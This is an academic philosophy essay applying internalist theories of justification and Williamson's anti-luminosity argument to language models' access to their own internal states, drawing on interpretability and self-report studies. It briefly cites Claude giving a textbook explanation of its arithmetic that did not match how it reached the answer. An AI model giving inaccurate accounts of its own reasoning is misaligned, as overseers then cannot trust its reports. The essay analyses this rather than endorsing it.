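A model would need to meet three conditions to use this reply. First, it would need a state that presents its content as true and doesn't just represent it. When Sonnet 4.5 imagined that JavaScript code was Python, "python" became prominent in the lens, but imagining isn't a seeming. A representation that separates true statements from false ones is a better candidate for the functional side of a seeming, although McAllister defines seemings by how they feel. Second, the model would have to base its answer on that state, and editing its activations can help test whether it does. Third, it would have to lack defeaters. A model that has stored warnings about how often language models make things up is more like the adult Norman than the toddler, unless it has also stored evidence that models are reliable about state capitals.

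### Four cases in a network

Neither Bergmann nor his critics discuss language models, so applying his distinction to them is a further step. Assume that a model believes "Austin", and that its "Texas" representation is a mental state that helps justify this belief. Researchers might then find any of four things:

| What happens | Example | Kind of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The state is poised for report | "Texas" is in the J-space, but the model doesn't mention it | Neither; at most potential weak awareness |
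| The model reports that something is unusual | "I notice an odd thought" | Neither |
| The model names the state | "I was thinking of Texas" | Weak |
| The model says why the state supports the answer | "I was thinking of Texas, and Austin is its capital" | Strong |

The disposition to say "Texas" isn't yet awareness of a state. A question might make the model weakly aware of the state, provided its report drew on the state that was already there. McAllister would count a conscious state as an object of weak awareness even without a report, but this state's place in the J-space doesn't show that it is conscious.

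Detecting an anomaly without identifying it also falls short, since it gives the model no access to a reason. This could count as weak awareness if the unusual state happened to be a justifier, because weak awareness doesn't require any particular description of its object. But Bergmann holds that a belief is unjustified if the believer takes its basis to be untrustworthy, even without good reason for doing so. A model that regarded the thought behind its answer as an intrusion might therefore lose justification by noticing it.

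The third case is weak awareness only if the report came from the state itself and the model did not infer it from its own answer. Even then, the report faces the subject's perspective objection. Like Jack describing his visual experience, the model might name Texas without connecting it to the answer.

In the fourth case, the model makes the connection. A plain derivation, such as "Dallas is in Texas, so the answer is Austin", is harder to grade, because it presents a fact about Dallas as relevant but doesn't mention any state of the model. If the justifier is that fact, the derivation expresses strong awareness. Most internalists would say that the justifier is the model's state of accepting the fact, in which case the derivation alone doesn't express strong awareness.

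Strong awareness of a good reason also doesn't guarantee that the believer relies on it. Gage cites Keith Lehrer's example of a lawyer who believes a tarot reading about his client's guilt. Because his job requires it, the lawyer then collects sound evidence of guilt and sees that it is relevant, but he would believe the reading even without that evidence. Claude's textbook explanation of how it added 36 and 59 may likewise show strong awareness of a good reason that did not produce the answer. Bergmann's requirement allows this because awareness of one justifier is enough to meet it.

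### Ways to stop or tame the regress

A model in the fourth case has met only the first requirement of strong awareness. Its judgement that Texas supports Austin must also be justified, so it faces the regress. The easiest way to stop the regress is to deny that the judgement needs justification. Gage argues that even a mistaken judgement of relevance can create a mental connection between the reason and the belief. He cites a pair of cases from Fumerton in which two people draw a conclusion that follows from their evidence, but only one sees that it follows, and the other seems unjustified.

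This pair shows the value of *correctly* seeing a connection, but gives much less support to a connection that the believer has invented. If Gage is right, a model would only need to link its reason to its answer in a way that seems correct from its own perspective. A made-up explanation could then provide that link, as long as the model based its answer on the reason and didn't add the explanation afterwards.

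In *A dilemma for internalism?*, Crisp (2010) argues that Bergmann's crucial premise about the regress is false and that Bergmann gives no good reason for it. As Gage explains, Crisp denies that the higher beliefs become more complex, because a believer can refer to the previous level by name, as in "X3 supports B3", instead of spelling out everything below it. Rogers and Matheson object that each of these beliefs must be justified, and that a believer will usually have to consider what "B3" stands for to justify a belief about it. This objection seems fair, since anyone can write "X999 supports B999" without having a reason to think it is true.

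Rogers and Matheson address the complexity by arguing that after the first few levels, the judgements only repeat the same material, so the same reasoning justifies all of them. Suppose you know that it is raining and that adding two negations to a sentence never changes whether it is true. You can then justifiably believe that the sentence with a thousand pairs of negations added is true, even though you couldn't follow it. This is a *de re* belief, here a belief about a proposition that you can pick out but can't fully grasp. In their main version, the series depends on it seeming to the believer that seemings justify beliefs.

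Their solution handles complexity better than Crisp's because it gives a reason why every level is in order. But it relies on a seeming to establish that seemings justify. They regard this circularity as harmless and point out that Bergmann himself allows people to rely on a source to form a justified belief that the source is reliable. A child who has never thought about justification is a greater problem, since to be justified in believing anything, she would apparently need to be able to reach this general view by reflection.

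Fales (2014), in *Turtle epistemology*, also defends strong awareness and partly agrees with Rogers and Matheson. He had earlier proposed a series in which each level adds "it is transparent that" to the one before. Bergmann concedes that adding "it is true that" repeatedly does no harm. Rogers and Matheson doubt that the same holds for transparency, because each new claim of transparency seems to need its own justification. For Fales's series to help a model, the support for the model's answer would have to be transparent to the model, and the fact that it is transparent would have to be transparent too.

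### A network with a fixed number of layers

The regress would be limited within one pass through a language model, because the network has a fixed number of layers. Gemma-3-4B-it has 34. If each judgement takes at least one layer, and a judgement about another judgement has to come in a later layer, one pass could contain a stack of at most 34 judgements. If each took three layers, the limit would be 11. Processing many tokens at once doesn't remove the limit, since information still has to move up through the layers to get from one judgement to the next.

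So no pass can contain an endless series of separate judgements, and a model can't have actual strong awareness if it requires such a series. A human brain can't complete endlessly many judgements at one moment either. But a general rule could still cover every level. Rogers and Matheson find it plausible that people tacitly believe that 10 is greater than 9, that 11 is greater than 9, and so on, without going through the numbers. A finite network could likewise have learned a rule for comparing numbers that gives the right answer for many pairs it has never processed. Their *de re* solution would require a model to have a similar rule about justification, as well as the seeming that supports it.

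Written text removes the limit on depth, because once the model has written B2, it can go on to write B3. But it can only ever write finitely many levels, so the text helps only if potential awareness is enough. Rogers and Matheson argue that potential awareness requires the believer to be able to form each judgement individually, but not all of them at once.

A model that writes every level out in full can't do even this. If B1 takes 10 words and each level adds 10 more, B(*n*) takes 10*n* words, and the first *N* levels together take

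10 + 20 + … + 10*N* = 5*N*(*N* + 1) words.

A hundred levels would fill 50,500 words and a thousand would fill just over five million. Eventually, a single level would be longer than the context window. Using names, as Crisp suggests, keeps each line short, and attention can retrieve what "B999" stands for as long as its definition is still in the window. But a model could also produce such a line by continuing an obvious pattern. To benefit from Crisp's reply, the model would need a reason to accept each level, not just the ability to write it.

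Researchers could partly test this by replacing one justifier in the series with an irrelevant fact. A model only continuing the pattern would probably continue the series, while one assessing the support should reject that level and stop relying on it. Even if the model passed, it would satisfy an access internalist who requires reflection only if writing and rereading a series of judgements counts as reflection.

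Egeland and Smithies don't require the ability to form the higher beliefs, so on their views the number of layers wouldn't by itself count against a model. Rogers and Matheson also suggest a compromise in which the believer must be strongly aware of the first justifier but only potentially aware of the rest, though they aren't sure they can defend drawing the line there. Under this compromise, a model would need to give a report of the fourth kind that drew on the state it described, and be able to defend that report if questioned.

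## Whether any internal state is reliably accessible to its owner

You can defend a report about one of your own states only if you can tell which states you are in. Access internalists often take this ability for granted with simple states, such as feeling cold. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that someone can feel cold without being in a position to know it. He calls a condition luminous if whoever is in it is in a position to know that they are, and he thinks that only trivial conditions, such as existing, could be luminous.

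### The slow morning

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she feels cold, she knows it. We can divide the morning into moments one millisecond apart, numbered from 0 to *n*. The change from one moment to the next is too small for her to notice.

Write C(*i*) for "she feels cold at moment *i*" and KC(*i*) for "she knows at moment *i* that she feels cold". As Srinivasan sets it out in *Are We Luminous?* (2013), the argument has four premises:

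1. Luminosity: C(*i*) → KC(*i*).
2. Margin for error: KC(*i*) → C(*i* + 1).
3. She feels cold at dawn: C(0).
4. She doesn't feel cold at noon: ¬C(*n*).

Premises 1 and 2 imply that if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next. Starting from dawn and applying this *n* times, we get C(*n*), which contradicts premise 4. The last two premises describe the morning, so we must reject either luminosity or the margin for error, and Williamson rejects luminosity.

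He accepts premise 2 because he thinks knowledge requires safety from error. In Srinivasan's example, a prankster has put a screen outside your window that shows rain. It happens to be raining, so your belief that it is raining is true, but it isn't knowledge, because you could easily have believed it just after the rain stopped. Similarly, if the woman no longer feels cold at moment *i* + 1 but could easily have gone on believing that she did, her belief a millisecond earlier was too lucky to be knowledge.

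The argument applies to any condition that can fade gradually. Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, gives the examples of a pain that subsides, an apparent computer that blurs as your eyesight fails, and its being rational for you to believe something. The last example is the most important for access internalists, because if your evidence can weaken by tiny steps, there may be a moment when it is still rational for you to hold a belief but you can't know that it is rational.

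### A model that slowly changes its mind

Williamson, Berker and Srinivasan don't discuss language models, but a parallel case is easy to construct. Suppose a model has to choose between "Austin" and "Houston", and researchers adjust its activations so that its probability for "Austin" falls from 0.99 to 0.01 in steps of 0.01, giving 99 cases. The condition is "I favour 'Austin'", which holds whenever that probability is above 0.5. Assume that favouring an answer is a state of the model and that its self-reports express beliefs about that state.

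Suppose also that when the model estimates its own probability, it can be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction (an invented figure). At 0.50 it might report anything from 0.45 to 0.55, so it could say that it favours "Austin" when it doesn't. If we count two cases as similar when they differ by no more than 0.05, the series divides as follows:

| Probability of "Austin" | Number of cases | Does the model favour "Austin"? | Can it know that it does? |
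|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.56 | 44 | Yes | The margin doesn't rule it out |
| 0.55 to 0.51 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 0.50 to 0.01 | 50 | No | No, because it is false |

At 0.53, for example, the model favours "Austin" and may well report this. But at 0.50, which is 0.03 away, it could have made the same report and been wrong, so its true belief at 0.53 is not safe. At 0.56, the nearest case in which the belief would be false is 0.06 away, outside the margin.

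Some critics suspect that the original argument relies on the vagueness of "feels cold", like the puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to destroy a heap. The model's series avoids this problem because "above 0.5" is not vague.

The argument applies to computers even though their calculations are deterministic. The same weights and text produce the same activations, at least if every step of the calculation is the same, so the same case leads to the same estimate. But safety depends on what happens in similar cases. One wording of the question might always add 0.04 to the model's estimate and another might always subtract 0.03. These errors wouldn't be random, but a model without information about them couldn't correct for them. The final report can also vary even when the activations don't, since the program usually picks tokens at random. Keeling and Street mention this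 as a problem for measuring a model's confidence by prompting it to report its confidence.

Precision would help more than determinism. If the error were less than 0.01, the case at 0.50 would no longer count as similar to the one at 0.51, and this series would contain no unknowable case. A critic could use smaller steps, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the steps can't shrink forever. A programmer could attach code that reads the probability and prints whether it is above 0.5. The code would always be right, but a network that learned the result only by reading the printed text would not have learned it by reflection.

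### A built-in link between state and belief

Berker objects that premise 2 doesn't follow from safety. Safety rules out false beliefs in similar cases. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief about it. A defender of Williamson could add that if she believes it at one moment, she also believes it at the next. But repeating that step leads to the absurd result that she still believes it at noon.

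Srinivasan's defence needs only a claim about dispositions. If you see a jar of 1,000 marbles and believe it contains a lot, you are disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999, even if on some occasion you don't. So the woman may happen to stop believing at exactly the right moment, but she could easily have kept believing a little longer while feeling just the same.

Berker thinks that repeating even this weaker step leads to the unacceptable result that someone could feel as hot as if she were at the centre of the sun and believe that she feels cold. Srinivasan accepts that someone could believe she feels cold while feeling extremely hot, perhaps after prolonged psychological priming. A chain of similar cases can end in a very dissimilar one, so this remote possibility doesn't threaten ordinary self-knowledge.

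This defence relies on the assumption that feelings and beliefs about them can occur separately. Berker suggests that the two may be constitutively linked, meaning that it is part of their nature to occur together. For someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold, believing that she does might require feeling cold. He objects that Williamson assumes there is no such link, when many defenders of luminosity hold their view because they accept one. Berker doesn't try to prove that the link exists.

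Williamson has a version of the argument meant to work even if the link exists. Suppose 80% confidence is enough for belief, and the woman's confidence falls just below 80% at the moment she stops feeling cold. She then has no false belief, but she is still almost 80% confident of something false. Williamson concludes that her belief a millisecond earlier consisted largely of misplaced confidence and was not reliable enough for knowledge. Berker replies that if her confidence falls in step with her feeling, her beliefs are as reliable as they could be. He compares her to a light designed to turn red when a room gets too warm, which we can rely on even though no real light changes colour instantaneously.

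Srinivasan answers with the example of Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full. When the glass is only a fifth full, he is still 20% confident that it is at least half full, so his confidence can match the water level perfectly without being perfectly reliable. Her better example is Mirra, who sees a row of real barns with a row of fakes behind it. Mirra believes something only when she is at least 70% confident of it. She is 70% confident that the first row consists of barns and 69% confident that the second does. She has no false belief, but it would be odd to say she knows that the first row consists of barns.

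The barn case is fairly convincing about perception, but it is less clear that it applies to feelings, since few of Williamson's opponents think that introspection works like perception. Srinivasan admits that if feeling cold were simply a matter of believing that you feel cold, examples about perception would be irrelevant. She thinks the drawback of this view is that self-knowledge would no longer be an achievement in the way other knowledge is.

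As an exception, she allows that a condition can be luminous if confidence drops abruptly at the point where the condition ends. She and Berker think that such drops are rare in physical systems, but they may be less rare in neural networks. When Gurnee and colleagues blended two country names, the activations in later layers tended to settle on one country or the other instead of changing gradually. If a model's leaning towards an answer flipped this abruptly, and its self-report flipped at the same point, the leaning might be luminous for that model.

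Favouring an answer may also be more like a belief than a feeling. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that the margin-for-error argument can't be straightforwardly extended to beliefs. He also defines a weaker property, brightness, which a state has if whoever is in it is in a position to believe that they are. At 0.53, a model that can correctly report favouring "Austin" could meet this standard even though its report falls short of knowledge.

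### States picked out by their reports

The states that Gurnee and colleagues found with the Jacobian lens look like good candidates for a constitutive link. The lens picks out representations by their average tendency to make a model say certain words, so a connection with reports is partly built into the method.

An average leaves room for exceptions, though. Suppose a pattern raises the probability of saying "Texas" by 0.20 in 90 contexts and lowers it by 0.10 in another 10. Its average effect is

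(90 × 0.20 − 10 × 0.10) ÷ 100 = 0.17.

The pattern counts as promoting "Texas", although it does the opposite in a tenth of the contexts. The link Berker describes would have to hold every time the subject had fully considered the matter. Even when the pattern leads the model to say "Texas", the model may be talking about a place and have no belief about its own state.

Srinivasan notes that philosophers often adopt constitutive accounts to save luminosity, so the existence of these accounts doesn't make luminosity more plausible. Similarly, if researchers use the lens to select states for their tendency to produce reports, it is no surprise that a model can report them. It would be more informative to find that the selected states include those that support the model's answers. The swaps of unspoken steps, such as "spider" for "ant", provide some evidence of this, but don't show that the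 connection is exact enough for luminosity.

### Access as justification instead of knowledge

Access internalists can avoid the argument by requiring justification where Williamson requires knowledge. Berker calls a condition lustrous if whoever is in it is in a position to believe *justifiably* that they are. Safety can't be a requirement on justification as it is on knowledge. A case always counts as similar to itself, so if a justified belief had to be true in all similar cases, every justified belief would be true. But you can be justified in believing that a book is on your desk at home when a burglar has just taken it. Likewise, for a few milliseconds after the woman stops feeling cold, she could still be justified in believing that she feels cold, so premise 2 has no plausible counterpart for justification.

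Smithies makes a related distinction between an epistemic and a doxastic position to know. Roughly, you are in an epistemic position to know something if you have the justification needed to know it, and in a doxastic position if you can also use that justification. He argues that Williamson hasn't ruled out conditions that are transparent in the epistemic sense, meaning that you are always in an epistemic position to know whether they obtain.

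*Why Justification Matters* explains why a person's abilities needn't limit her justification. Drugs or brainwashing can leave someone unable to believe what her evidence supports, but this excuses her without changing what the evidence supports. Smithies compares justification to ideals in chess or morality, which may be impossible for anyone to meet. On his view, the woman's tendency to go on believing a moment too long could limit how well she uses her justification, not what she has justification to believe.

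He also extends J*p* ↔ JJ*p*, the principle that you have justification exactly when you have justification to believe that you have it, to cases where justification is missing:

¬J*p* ↔ J¬J*p*.

He reasons that if you lack justification to believe something, you have justification either to disbelieve it or to suspend judgement, and that this fact is accessible too. Together, the two principles leave no hidden boundary between having justification and lacking it, even when the evidence fades gradually. This is very demanding, and it is believable only because the access is idealised. A model could therefore have access in this sense even if none of its self-reports were accurate.

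*A Simple Theory of Introspection* limits the guarantee to mental states insofar as they affect which beliefs are justified for you. If you could have justification to doubt that you were in such a state, you could also have justification for the kind of irrational combination that Smithies's reductio rules out. A network's information about parts of speech would be covered only if it justified something.

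Rosenkranz (2021), in *What’s wrong with internalism?*, rejects standard accessibilism because too few conditions are luminous, but still tries to make justification luminous. Write K*p* for "one is in a position to know that *p*". On his account,

J*p* ↔ ¬K¬K*p*.

You have justification to believe something if you are in no position to know that you are in no position to know it.

The probability series shows how this could work. Assume that only the margin of 0.05 limits what the model can know, so that from 0.56 upwards it can know that it favours "Austin". At 0.53 it can't know this, but it also can't know that it can't, because 0.53 is within 0.05 of 0.56. It therefore has justification to believe that it favours "Austin". The same is true down to 0.51, but not at 0.50, so in this series the model has justification in exactly the cases where it favours the answer.

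However, if the same margin also limited what the model could know about its own justification, the model could know that it had this justification only at 0.56 or above. The justification would not be luminous. Rosenkranz defends his account against anti-luminosity arguments, and to apply it here he would have to deny that the margin works the same way at this higher level.

### How accurately models report a graded state

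Williamson's argument concerns small errors near a boundary. A model's reports of its confidence could also be wrong by a wide margin, and only experiments can show whether they are. The confidence a model states can differ from the probability it gives to an answer, and both can differ from how often it is right. Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true.

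A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without reflecting its internal state. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving each answer an output probability of 95%, and 80 answers are right. Stating 80% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't match the output probabilities, while stating 95% would match them but be overconfident. Keeling and Street quote Lin and colleagues' remark that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". An access internalist should therefore care more about whether stated confidence matches the model's internal state than about whether it matches the model's accuracy.

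It isn't always clear which number represents the internal state. If Gemma had said it was 98% confident in "Volvo Buses" on the Volvo B58 question, its statement would have matched the probability it gave to that answer being correct, but not its near-zero probability of producing it.

As Freedman and Toni recount, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. But Freedman and Toni's own work in 2025 suggested that the degrees of confidence models report don't satisfy basic axioms of probability. A model would violate one, for example, if it said that rain was 70% likely and no rain 50% likely. Such a model either misreports its confidence or has incoherent confidence.

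Their 2026 study of choices between drugs, policies and software didn't ask about confidence, but it did test a graded self-report. They modelled a language model's probability *p* of choosing option A over option B as

log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *β*(0) + Σ *β*(*f*) *d*(*f*).

Here *d*(*f*) is how many levels better A is on attribute *f*, *β*(*f*) is that attribute's weight, and *β*(0) is any general preference for the option labelled A. Suppose *β*(0) is zero and the drugs differ only in efficacy and safety. Drug A is two levels better on efficacy, which has a weight of 1, and one level worse on safety, which has a weight of 1.5. The sum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so *p* is about 0.62, and efficacy favours A most.

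Freedman and Toni asked the same language model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1. They tested four families of models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without thinking first. The highest-scoring attribute matched the one the statistical model picked out 61% of the time, about as often as when the language models simply named an attribute. The rate ranged from 32% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without thinking to 82.5% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies after thinking.

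The self-reports were not random, since the models almost never named an irrelevant attribute as the most important when the researchers substituted one, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. When models simply named an attribute, thinking beforehand improved agreement for Qwen3-14B on all three subjects but reduced it for Ministral-3-14B. Freedman and Toni treat the statistical model as a reconstruction of what drove the choices rather than direct access to the truth. It predicted Ministral's choices less well in the thinking version, so a worse reconstruction may explain some of the drop in agreement.

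Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing internal confidence, because they asked Llama 3 70B which of three levels its layers' support for an answer fell into. The model was right about half the time. With an error of at most 0.05, it would have been right at least 80% of the time if support ranged evenly from 0 to 1 and the levels were equal in width. Mistakes could then occur only within 0.05 of the two boundaries between levels, which is 20% of the range.

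### General limits and the errors of particular models

Williamson's argument applies to people as much as to models, and it does not undermine most self-knowledge. In the probability series, the model can be wrong about whether it favours "Austin" only when the probability is between 0.46 and 0.55, so it is right in at least 89 of the 99 cases. Merlo argues in *Privileged access without luminosity* that someone who accepts Williamson's conclusion can still hold that our beliefs about our own mental states are mostly or even always right.

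The errors researchers have measured in models seem to go well beyond this. Near-ties between two attributes might explain some of the mismatches in Freedman and Toni's study, but probably not all. Llama's results were no better than those of classifiers that saw only the names in the question. These errors come from particular models and tasks, and better training might reduce them. People also often misidentify the causes of their choices, so showing that models are worse would require giving people the same tests.

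The two problems affect the main views differently:

| View | If Williamson is right | If a model's self-reports are often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One can always know one's justifiers | False of people and models | Also false of that model far from any boundary |
| One must be aware, or able to become aware, of some justifier | Survives, but awareness may fall short of knowledge | The model may lack justification where access fails |
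| J*p* ↔ JJ*p* | Survives, since justification doesn't require safety | Survives, since it doesn't require accurate reports |
| McAllister's causal access | Survives | Survives if the state can still directly cause a rational belief |
| Mentalism | Survives | Survives, but it may be harder to tell which mental states the model has |

The measured errors are therefore the more serious problem for an access internalist who requires real awareness. A believer who can't detect her reasons in borderline cases may still have access to most of them, but a model may have no such access if it misidentifies what its answer depends on even in clear cases. The model might still do better on other tasks or with a different prompt.

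Mentalism doesn't require anyone to know which mental states they are in. If two models are exactly alike mentally and both assign "Austin" a probability of 0.53, M implies that they are equally justified, whether or not either can tell that it favours that answer. Silins defines internalism by what it implies about victims of systematic deception, so he similarly argues that objections to access requirements don't refute it.

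Williamson's argument threatens one reason for restricting mentalism to non-factive states. Roughly, the reason is that you can always know what your evidence is, but you can't always know whether you are in a factive state, such as seeing that it is raining, so factive states don't determine your evidence. *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency* explains that this reason fails if non-factive states are no more transparent than factive ones.

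The restriction matters for the two models trained on identical text about the lighthouse at Tarn Point. Suppose again that they have beliefs. If knowing were one of the mental states that justify, model A could know that the light was green, but model B, whose text was false, could only believe it. M would then no longer imply that the two models were equally justified. A mentalist who wants to keep that implication needs a reason for excluding factive states that doesn't depend on transparency, such as the intuition that a deceived twin is as justified as you are.
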